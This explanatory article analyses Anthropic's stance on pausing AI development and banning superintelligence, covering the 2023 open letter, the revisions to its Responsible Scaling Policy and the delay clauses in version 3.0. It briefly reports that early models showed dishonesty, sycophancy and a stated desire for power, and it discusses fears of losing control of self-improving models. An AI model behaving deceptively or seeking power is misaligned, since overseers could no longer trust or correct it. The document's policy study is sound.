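# Anthropic's public positions on pausing AI development and prohibiting superintelligence

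## What is being asked when someone asks Anthropic to pause?

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco. It makes Claude, a family of large language models used as a chatbot and as an agent for writing and running software. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021, according to Exame's *Setor de IA assumiu dívidas de US$ 100 bi* (2025). It became the first publicly traded frontier AI company when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). A frontier AI company is one whose models are among the most capable in existence, and Anthropic's founding premise is that at least one of these companies should put safety first.

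Since 2023, open letters, protesters, researchers and some departing Anthropic staff have called on the company to stop or pause developing more capable AI, or to back a ban on "superintelligence". The decision would rest with a small group. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), its seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote the co-founders or the trust, so they could not force or forbid a pause by voting.

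Asking Anthropic to pause is awkward because it means asking the company to stop building frontier models, which both its founding premise and a further argument by its chief executive depend on. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out the founding premise, that safety research has to use frontier models. The company argued that the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how the methods change as models grow. It also expected that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models would produce convincing evidence of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a co-founder, makes the further argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top", in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a company known for responsible practices attracts good recruits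 and customers, and that rivals then copy the practices. He concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

### How a frontier model is made

A "pause" can apply to any of several stages in a model's life cycle. The first is pretraining, in which a model acquires its basic abilities from an enormous body of data. This is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November 2026. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company would wait at least six weeks, until January, according to an Associated Press report that WPXI carried as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. UA.News reports that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research,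 so the pause affected only one large training run.

Later training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and developers train it towards the answers those people prefer. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, the model does part of the human raters' work by assessing answers against a written set of principles. Developers can halt training even when a model is well advanced. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had stopped training its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, and only afterwards gave a small group of users access to it.

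The next stage is internal use, which outsiders easily overlook. A company can use a new model on its own code and experiments without selling it to anyone. By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to *When AI builds itself*, a company post of 4 June 2026. An unreleased model can therefore already be speeding up work on its successor. Anthropic has adopted a restriction aimed only at this stage. It now waits 14 days before a new frontier model can help improve the next one, as Parekh (2026) describes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

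A company can hold back a model's release, the last stage and the one the public notices, while continuing the earlier work. Anthropic did this with its first Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research instead of deploying publicly. Anthropic said this was partly because it wanted to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. A halt to release may satisfy someone who wants to protect the public from a model's misuse, but not someone who fears losing control of the model inside the laboratory, since that could happen before release. Amodei's proposals for legislation treat the stages separately, letting regulators block a model's training, its internal use or its release, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

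Most of the recent demands concern recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which can then build better ones. It is "full" when no human is involved, but speakers often drop the adjective, which can make two statements from the same company seem to conflict. In June 2026 Anthropic defined recursive self-improvement as a system designing its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote that "we are not there yet". Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei used the term for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic. Both statements can be true because they use different definitions. But a demand to halt *full* self-improvement would apply to something Anthropic says it has not reached, while a demand to halt AI-assisted development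 would require it to change how it now writes most of its code.

### What stops, who stops, and what ends the stop

A *pause* is a temporary halt to training or developing more capable AI systems, with some condition for resuming. A *moratorium* is a pause that many developers observe together, either because a government orders it or because they have all agreed to it. A *prohibition* is a legal ban on developing a kind of AI that lasts indefinitely unless stated conditions are met. In ordinary speech, people use these words interchangeably, so refusing one can be mistaken for refusing all three.

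The first widely noticed demand for a pause was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, published in March 2023. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the companies would not agree, governments were to "step in and institute a moratorium", as Fortune (2023) reported. The letter also called for the pause to be verifiable, meaning that each party could confirm the others had stopped, but according to Fortune it did not explain how.

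The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a quite different demand, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which is AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The institute's definition is a little stricter and requires AI to significantly outperform *all* humans on essentially all such tasks. The signatories set no end date and would lift the ban only once there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". A company could in principle meet the first condition with good enough research, but the second is outside any laboratory's control because the public could reject even a system that experts consider safe.

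Unlike proposed bans that could later be lifted, a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). If passed, it would bind only those subject to American law.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers regard superintelligence as an extinction risk, has put forward a version that covers every country. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. They argue that the halt should be global because developers elsewhere would otherwise catch up. If the United States paused alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months.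 If the two countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The proposed halt would last until the dangers had been dealt with, potentially for decades.

A ban on superintelligence could also forbid building new models on the scale of ones people already use, which someone signing a statement against superintelligence might not expect. Nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities, so the draft by Scher and colleagues sets the limit low. It would forbid any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the limit. Their draft would also restrict research into better algorithms,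 because otherwise developers could keep improving their models without larger runs.

In a *unilateral pause*, one developer stops regardless of what its rivals do. In a *conditional pause*, it commits to stopping if specified rivals stop too. Anthropic made this distinction in June 2026. It wrote that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that doing so "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause. It also wrote that it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if the other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. The statement is a forecast rather than a commitment, and it includes no date or named rival.

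In the same post, Anthropic wrote that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The 2023 letter specified little by that standard. It called for a pause that would start immediately and last a minimum number of months, and it named no one to judge. The postponed pretraining run of November 2026 does have a rough condition for resuming, since Amodei said he would extend the delay if safety progress did not satisfy the company by January. Anthropic, the company that is pausing, also decides when to resume.

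Much of the argument over Anthropic's position comes from leaving part of the question unspecified, such as who would pause. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and added that the company would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He did not say in that passage who would pause. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, takes him to mean a halt by Anthropic or by the United States while China carries on, because the first reason Amodei gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. But his other two reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that it can be built safely, would also count against a worldwide halt. Mowshowitz reasonably asks him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined.

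In a separate dispute, "moratorium" refers to the 2025 attempt to block US states from making their own AI laws, which would have halted regulation rather than development. thezvi quotes Amodei as saying he "publicly fought against" it.

### Whose words count as Anthropic's

Company policy carries the most weight. The main document is the Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, in which Anthropic sets out the safeguards its models need as they grow more capable. Anthropic can rewrite the policy, but outsiders can judge the company's conduct against it while it is in force. Posts under the company's name carry the next most weight. In them, Anthropic states what it thinks, but only sometimes what it will do. Saying "we believe it would be good for the world" to have an option is much weaker than saying "we will".

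Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive and a co-founder, but the essays on his personal website mostly express his own views. They can also contain company commitments. In the September 2026 essay, he declared that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's. That statement puts the company's reputation at stake in a way that his opinions about China do not. The November essay describes voluntary measures that Anthropic has taken, but, as Diario TI points out, Amodei presents them as experiments and not as permanent commitments.

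Interviews and remarks to the press rank lower, because the speaker is answering off the cuff and the journalist picks the quotation. When Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said in February 2026 that the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training alone, he was giving a senior insider's account of the company's reasoning. Many readers see the remark second-hand, in articles such as Nolan's *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (2026). Other employees speak for themselves. In a footnote to its June post, Anthropic said that the staff quotations there reflect individual views and are "not official company positions". The Indian Express reported that a researcher resigned in September 2026 because he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. He too was speaking for himself, so his departure is evidence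 of what some people inside the company feared, but it is little evidence of what Anthropic would agree to.

Press headlines on this subject have been unreliable. Fortune's headline on Nolan's article about the June 2026 post had Anthropic urging "a global pause on development", but the post contains no such call. It supports giving the world the *option* of slowing or pausing, and promises research on the verification that a pause would need. Nolan's own text is more accurate, since she adds the condition that several laboratories in several countries would have to agree. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, went further, saying that the company had called on the major laboratories to slow down or temporarily pause. Scientific American accurately reported that frontier companies "should be ready to slow down".

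The same thing happened in the autumn. In a subheading of *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, Homeland Security Newswire asked whether Amodei's September proposal was "a safety pause or a strategic retreat", although Amodei had written that pacing, his word for slowing the growth of capabilities, "does not mean halting model training". When he postponed the pretraining run in November, UA.News announced "a six-week pause", based on an essay in which he called pausing undesirable.

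## How did Anthropic answer the 2023 call for a six-month moratorium?

Anthropic does not seem to have responded publicly to the letter when it came out. Dario Amodei did not sign it, and the reason he now gives for rejecting a pause in 2023 comes from an essay he published three and a half years later. He and the company made statements in 2023 that are relevant to the letter but don't mention it, and some of them are hard to reconcile with his later explanation.

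### The letter and who signed it

The Future of Life Institute wanted "all key actors" to pause training systems beyond GPT-4. But according to its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the pause would not have stopped AI research in general or the use of systems already on the market.

The institute mainly objected that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. It argued that "unelected tech leaders" should not decide whether to automate away all jobs or risk losing control of civilisation. It quoted OpenAI's recent statement that the most advanced projects might at some point need independent review before training, and a limit on how fast their computing power grew, and replied, "That point is now." It cited human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos, among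 other cases, to show that societies can stop a dangerous technology.

The best-known signatories were Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Some heads of AI companies also signed, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture. The Future of Life Institute's May 2023 list of prominent signatories includes three researchers from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and nobody from Anthropic. That list was only a sample of the more than 27,000 names, so some Anthropic employees may have signed. Any name on the full list would need checking, because the institute was slow to remove false ones. Commenters in *FLI open letter*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, noticed that the AI researcher Yann LeCun's name had appeared although he had not signed.

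Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind did not sign either. A day after the letter's release, Meyer (2023) reported in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* that the letter had drawn little response from the companies at the centre of the dispute, such as OpenAI, Microsoft and Google. No comment on the letter from Anthropic or its founders appears in that report, in the company's strategy statement of the same month, or in the written and spoken record of Amodei's Senate testimony in July. A founder may still have commented in an interview or on social media.

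The pause never happened. No firm policy put it into effect, according to Gizmodo's 2026 article *Anthropic Sorta Calls for Pause on AI Development*, and Musk launched his own AI company a few months after signing the open letter.

### What Anthropic was saying at the time

*Core Views on AI Safety* came out on 8 March 2023, two weeks before the letter's date, so it cannot be a reply, but it is the best evidence of what Anthropic thought about halting AI at the time. It makes the case for doing safety research on frontier models and includes a plan in case that research fails.

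Anthropic did not know how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and sorted the possible scenarios by difficulty. In optimistic scenarios, existing methods are largely sufficient. In intermediate ones, catastrophe is possible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", and the company wrote that "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems" if that is the case. Its role would then be to collect the evidence and raise the alarm. It also described a "near-pessimistic" scenario, in which the world might put its efforts into safety research while "halting AI progress in the meantime".

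That last idea is close to what the Future of Life Institute proposed two weeks later, since both involve stopping for a while to work on safety. The institute thought it was reason enough to stop that companies were racing to build AI they did not understand. Anthropic wanted signs that the safety problem was close to insoluble, and it did not believe that the systems available in March 2023 posed "an imminent concern".

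Anthropic's trigger would be hard to use because, as the company itself warned, the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until somebody builds a very powerful system, and the signs might be sudden and hard to spot. It therefore said it should always act as though it might be in a bad scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it was not. Anthropic took this rule as a reason to gather evidence, which it thought required working with models near the frontier, although a strict reader could take it as an argument for the letter, since nobody had sufficient evidence in 2023. Anthropic wrote that too much caution would leave the most safety-conscious researchers studying systems far behind everyone else's.

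Anthropic wrote that it might prefer the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected to happen. It also planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond certain capabilities only if they met safety standards. This plan led to the Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023.

In May 2023 Amodei signed a different statement, a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers* (Meyer, 2023) reported that Altman signed it too. So did Bengio and Russell, who had also signed the March letter. The statement contains no specific demands, so a chief executive could sign it and still approve a larger training run. But Amodei's signature makes it unlikely that he stayed off the March letter because he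 thought the danger was imaginary.

Amodei (2023) gave his fullest account of his reasoning that year in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, for a Senate subcommittee hearing on 25 July. He asked why anyone should build the technology if the risks are so severe, and gave three answers. First, the benefits would be profound if people could control the risks. Second, giving up the technology in the United States would hand it to adversaries. Third, the best protections against powerful AI often involve powerful AI, so being at the frontier is useful for safety work.

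These answers respond to someone who wants America to abandon AI, but the letter asked only for a six-month pause. That would have delayed the benefits by about six months. It would not have helped an adversary that also paused, though it might have helped one that refused. The third answer is the most relevant because it raises the question of whether the models that existed then were good enough to do useful safety work on.

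Amodei was also open to slowing down. He wanted new models to have to pass rigorous safety tests at regular checkpoints during training and before release. Because AI systems were so hard to control, he wrote, such standards might well cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and "this may be a necessary outcome". He hoped companies would instead compete to meet the standards first. So four months after the letter, he accepted that AI development might have to slow down, provided that failed tests caused the delay, whereas the letter's pause would have applied to everyone at once, whatever their tests found.

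Anthropic launched Claude 2 that same month, within the six months the letter had asked for. The launch would have broken the letter's terms only if Claude 2 was more powerful than GPT-4, and Amodei did not claim in his testimony that it was.

The pause came up once at the hearing, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, mentioned the experts who wanted one and said "I don't think it's going to happen". He compared the industry to a gold rush and soon moved on to which countries were America's closest competitors. Nobody asked Amodei about a pause, and he did not volunteer a view. Bengio and Russell, who were on the same panel, did not respond to the remark either.

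### The explanation Amodei gave in 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slower AI progress and explained why he had not wanted it earlier. He wrote that pausing or slowing AI "made little sense back then", and linked to the 2023 letter. The question, he wrote, was always what anyone would do with the extra time. He said the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, manipulation, cheating or cyberattacks. Trying to fix their alignment (whether they pursued the aims their makers intended) felt to him like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and he thinks even one or two extra years spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

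This is a judgement about 2023 that he made in 2026. There is no record of him giving it as a reason at the time, but he probably believed something like it. At the hearing, when Blumenthal asked him about AutoGPT, a program that made chatbots take actions on the internet, he replied that such systems were "not particularly effective at that yet". *Core Views* also contains half of the argument, that the most serious problems may appear only near human level.

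The comparison with bacteria goes too far, though, and Anthropic's own work from the time is the best evidence against it. In *Core Views*, Anthropic reported that existing systems already showed dishonesty, sycophancy and a stated desire for power. It proposed training traits such as deception into models too small to be dangerous, so that researchers could isolate and study them. It also reported finding a mechanism inside small language models that seemed to explain much of their ability to learn from the text in a prompt. This work doesn't settle how a far more capable system would behave, but researchers could learn much more from it than a biologist could learn about human psychology from bacteria.

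Amodei even gave the senators examples of what could be done in six months. He said that in the six months since Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, the company had become "better and better" at making its model follow written principles. In another six-month study, the company and biosecurity experts examined whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. They found that the AI systems of the day could fill in some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei testified that the officials he briefed found the results disquieting, and that Anthropic then added protections to its deployed model.

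Amodei could fairly reply that these studies dealt with misuse and with following instructions, whereas his essay is mostly about AI agents that deceive people or attack things they were not told to attack. He could also reply that Anthropic did the work without anybody pausing.

Amodei's argument can be made stronger than the version he wrote. For alignment research, the important period starts when models are capable enough to learn from and ends when they are capable enough to cause a catastrophe. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed both dates by about six months, leaving researchers with no more time between them. A slowdown that begins after models are capable enough to learn from would lengthen that period. If Amodei is right about how little researchers could learn from the early models, this is a good reason to save a pause for later.

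A pause in 2023 could have been useful because much of the work of making AI safe does not require capable models. Legislatures drafting laws and companies securing their servers against theft mainly need time before the danger arrives. For them, six months gained in 2023 is worth as much as six months gained in 2026, and arguably more, because they could start earlier. The Future of Life Institute's letter called for this kind of work, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, an auditing system, legal liability for harm and public funding for safety research.

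In July 2023, Amodei asked the Senate for several similar measures: strict security standards for stored models, compulsory testing, and funding for the science of measuring what AI systems can do. He told the senators he feared that the tests and countermeasures would not be ready soon enough, and that the biological risks could arrive in 2025 or 2026. He added that moving chip production to the United States might take five to seven years. Given these concerns, one good use of extra time would have been to prepare the tests and countermeasures.

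Amodei also partly concedes the point in the 2026 essay, with an argument that applied equally in 2023. Just after dismissing the earlier calls for a pause, he writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that slowing down would give it more time to deliberate.

### Would anyone have used the six months well?

A better objection to the letter is that the six months would probably have been wasted. The institute listed what it wanted, but gave no timetable and did not say who would write the shared safety protocols. It published its policy recommendations, *Policymaking in the Pause*, three weeks after the letter's date. The protocols were supposed to make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but Anthropic had just written that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to behave well reliably, and six months was unlikely to change that.

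Verification had a similar problem. The letter called for a pause that was verifiable from the start. Tracking large pools of computing power would help outsiders check that the laboratories had stopped, but the letter proposed developing that tracking during the pause.

Congress was not moving quickly either. A pause that began when the letter came out would have been about two-thirds over by the July hearing. Senator Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, complained at the hearing that he had seen plenty of talk about the big technology companies but "absolutely zero movement" towards a vote on meaningful legislation. A pause might have created more urgency, but it could just as easily have reduced it.

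Other people rejected the letter for reasons unrelated to how capable the models were. Hassabis later explained that a six-month moratorium would not help, because the whole world would have to join, including China, and nobody could monitor it. He thought a much longer halt could do harm, because chips and data centres would keep improving in the meantime. Once it ended, far more people would have enough computing power to build dangerous systems, and the few leading companies that knew one another would no longer be in control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little and he wanted governments to shut down frontier development outright. His colleague Nate Soares, who ran the institute, signed anyway.

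In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz expected the pause to have very little effect on the pace of progress, even if it interrupted training at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He still thought it important, almost entirely as a symbol and a precedent, because it could build good habits and help prepare for later cooperation. Amodei overlooks this use of the time in his question. Amodei now wants rival companies and governments to coordinate on the speed of AI development, and they would have no earlier attempt to learn from.

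## What did Anthropic promise to halt by itself, and what is left of that promise?

Six months after the open letter, Anthropic promised to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy now requires a delay in only two situations. Both depend on its competitors, and Anthropic itself judges whether either applies.

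### The promise of September 2023

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It dealt only with catastrophes, meaning events on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic borrowed the structure from the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous organisms. Each "AI Safety Level" set out the safeguards required for a given degree of capability.

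Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself without human help. Anthropic did not define level 4, but promised to do so before training a level 3 model.

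The policy separated the danger of having a model from the danger of letting people use it. "Containment measures" mainly protected the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Anthropic could not train a level 3 model until they were in place. "Deployment measures", such as having experts try to extract dangerous information from the model, had to be ready before anyone used it, inside or outside the company. If only deployment measures were missing, Anthropic could still train the model.

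Anthropic therefore committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to comply with the safety procedures. "Scaling" covered better algorithms as well as more computing power. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government, the company called this commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

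Anthropic also set out how a pause would start. It would test a model every three months and each time the model's "effective compute" grew fourfold. Effective compute counts better training methods as if they were extra computing power. The tests were supposed to trigger early, leaving a sixfold buffer before the model became dangerous. If a test triggered and the containment measures for the next level were ready, Anthropic would apply them and continue. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write better tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them.

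Two other provisions made the promise more believable. Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and it ruled out using its rivals as an excuse. It wrote in a footnote on measuring risk that "just because other language models pose a catastrophic risk" did not make it acceptable for its own models to do so.

The promise was always revocable, because the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, as long as Anthropic published the change before acting on it. Anthropic also said it could imagine loosening the rules substantially in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, but only in consultation with governments. But the promise made no exception for ordinary commercial competition.

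### Changes before 2026

Anthropic kept the central promise in the next three versions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), version 2.0, described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic repeated this in versions 2.1 and 2.2 (both 2025). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, also treats the commitment to pause as lasting until version 3.0.

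But Anthropic loosened the rules for when the promise would take effect. In October 2024 it dropped the sixfold buffer and replaced fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold. It doubled the interval between rounds of testing to six months. It also turned the self-replication threshold into a "checkpoint", so reaching it would trigger more testing and preparation but would not automatically require stricter safeguards.

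Anthropic admitted at the same time that it had broken the letter of the first policy in small ways. For example, it had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

In March 2025 Anthropic dropped the rule that it must define the next level's tests by the time it reached the current level. That rule had been the main protection against reaching a dangerous capability with no agreed safeguard for it. Two months later, in version 2.2 of its policy, the company stopped requiring level 3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It activated the level 3 safeguards the same month.

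Anthropic gave plausible reasons for most of these changes. For example, it said the three-month schedule had forced its teams to test often instead of thoroughly. But each revision left more to the company's judgement.

### What version 3.0 dropped and kept

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding safeguards are now in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

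This removed the general duty to pause when safeguards are not ready, the duty to plan the company's finances around a possible pause, and the refusal to use rivals as an excuse. Anthropic may now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its own model adds little danger ("marginal risk") to what other companies' models already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve it. Anthropic must also explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

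Anthropic kept the level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, which it says it will maintain or improve whatever others do. It still has a senior employee responsible for the policy and a channel for staff to report breaches. It added Risk Reports, to be published every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that are explicitly "not hard commitments".

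Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed one roadmap goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. The goal was to develop a method of finding ways around its biological and chemical safeguards that did at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes another goal, a policy framework on the speed of AI development. But missing a roadmap goal does not oblige Anthropic to hold back a model.

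The only remaining part of the pause clause is in an appendix about competitors. Anthropic must delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must keep delaying until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

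In the other situation, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. Anthropic must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. If only one competitor adopts a better safeguard, Anthropic promises a "significant effort" to match it but not necessarily a delay. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* therefore overstated the new policy when it summarised it as a commitment to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts.

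Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July 2026, appears to be the latest. It keeps both delay clauses but defines "highly capable" in more detail. The definition is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is automating the research. For example, if effective scale normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double speed.

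This is a high bar. Anthropic specified in July that AI progress at a constant speed would not count as a doubling, even if it would have been far slower without AI's help. A model could write most of the company's code without meeting the definition. A model that helps a well-funded team design a new biological weapon would not trigger either delay clause unless it was also "highly capable" in this sense.

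PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported that version 3.0 had dropped explicit references to pausing. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic called this a clarification, which is fair, since a company is always free to pause. In November 2026, Anthropic chose to pause the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026).

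Version 3.2 made a more substantial change by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

### A safeguard that is three months late

Suppose that a model crosses a threshold during training, the safeguard it needs is three months late, and a rival is one month away from an equally capable model.

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic would pause training. If its analysis confirmed that the model was close to the next level, and the missing safeguard was a containment measure, the pause would last three months. The rival would catch up after one month and could be two months ahead when Anthropic resumed. Anthropic would still have to pause, because a competitor a month behind is not the kind of emergency the policy described. To resume sooner, Anthropic would have to amend the policy publicly. If the missing safeguard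 was a deployment measure, training could continue, but nobody could use the model for three months.

Under the 2026 policy, the consequence of a missing safeguard depends on which safeguard it is. Releasing a model without one of the level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons would contradict what Anthropic says it will do regardless of competitors, but the policy does not make a pause automatic. If Anthropic departs from the practices in its last Risk Report, it has to track and report the change.

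The missing safeguard could instead be one that Anthropic only recommends for the industry, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced foreign hackers. Then Anthropic would not have to wait, even if the model was "highly capable", because a rival would soon have one too. It would have to explain its decision in a Risk Report, and get the approval of the board and the trust if it relied heavily on the marginal-risk argument. But if that rival and all the other relevant competitors could already make a strong case that their models were safe, Anthropic would have to wait until it could make as strong a case.

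When the rival is further behind, the lead clause can require a delay, but only until the safeguard is ready or the lead stops being significant, whichever comes first. Anthropic has not said how many months count as significant. The table is based on the assumptions that a significant lead is at least three months, that the model is "highly capable", that the rival keeps working at the same speed, and that finishing the safeguard is enough to make the safety case.

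| How far behind the rival is | Delay under the 2023 policy | Delay under the 2026 lead clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | None |
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 month |
| 12 months | 3 months | 3 months |

The 2026 clause gives the same protection as the old one only when Anthropic is far ahead of its competitors. It requires little or nothing in a close race, when a company is most tempted to neglect safety.

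### Why Anthropic said it changed the policy

The policy's stated reason is what Anthropic calls a collective action problem. If one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, those others set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research. In a TIME interview that Futurism quotes, Jared Kaplan said it did not make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". According to Slashdot, Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously.

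Competition cannot be the whole explanation, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said it had known when it wrote the first policy that one company might find the later safeguards difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped that by the time they were needed, the world would clearly see the danger and governments would help. Instead, governments acted slowly and the political climate turned against regulation. This reasonably explains why the plan failed, but it also shows that the original promise depended on a condition that Anthropic had not written into the pause clause.

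Anthropic also found its thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

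This ambiguity explains why Anthropic struggled to persuade other companies and governments to act. It is a weaker reason for Anthropic to drop its own promise, because the 2023 policy had called for cautious tests with a margin for error. Anthropic says that when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards.

The best argument for the change is that some safeguards may be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that SL5, its highest security level for model weights, is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. A promise to wait for a safeguard like that could mean stopping indefinitely. However, the strictest security that Anthropic recommends to the industry in version 3.0 is roughly SL4, RAND's next level down, so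 the SL5 example does not show that Anthropic's own recommendations are unachievable.

Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would undermine the intent of the policy. This was the right decision, because a weak safeguard under the old name would have kept the appearance of a promise to pause and made the change much harder for outsiders to notice.

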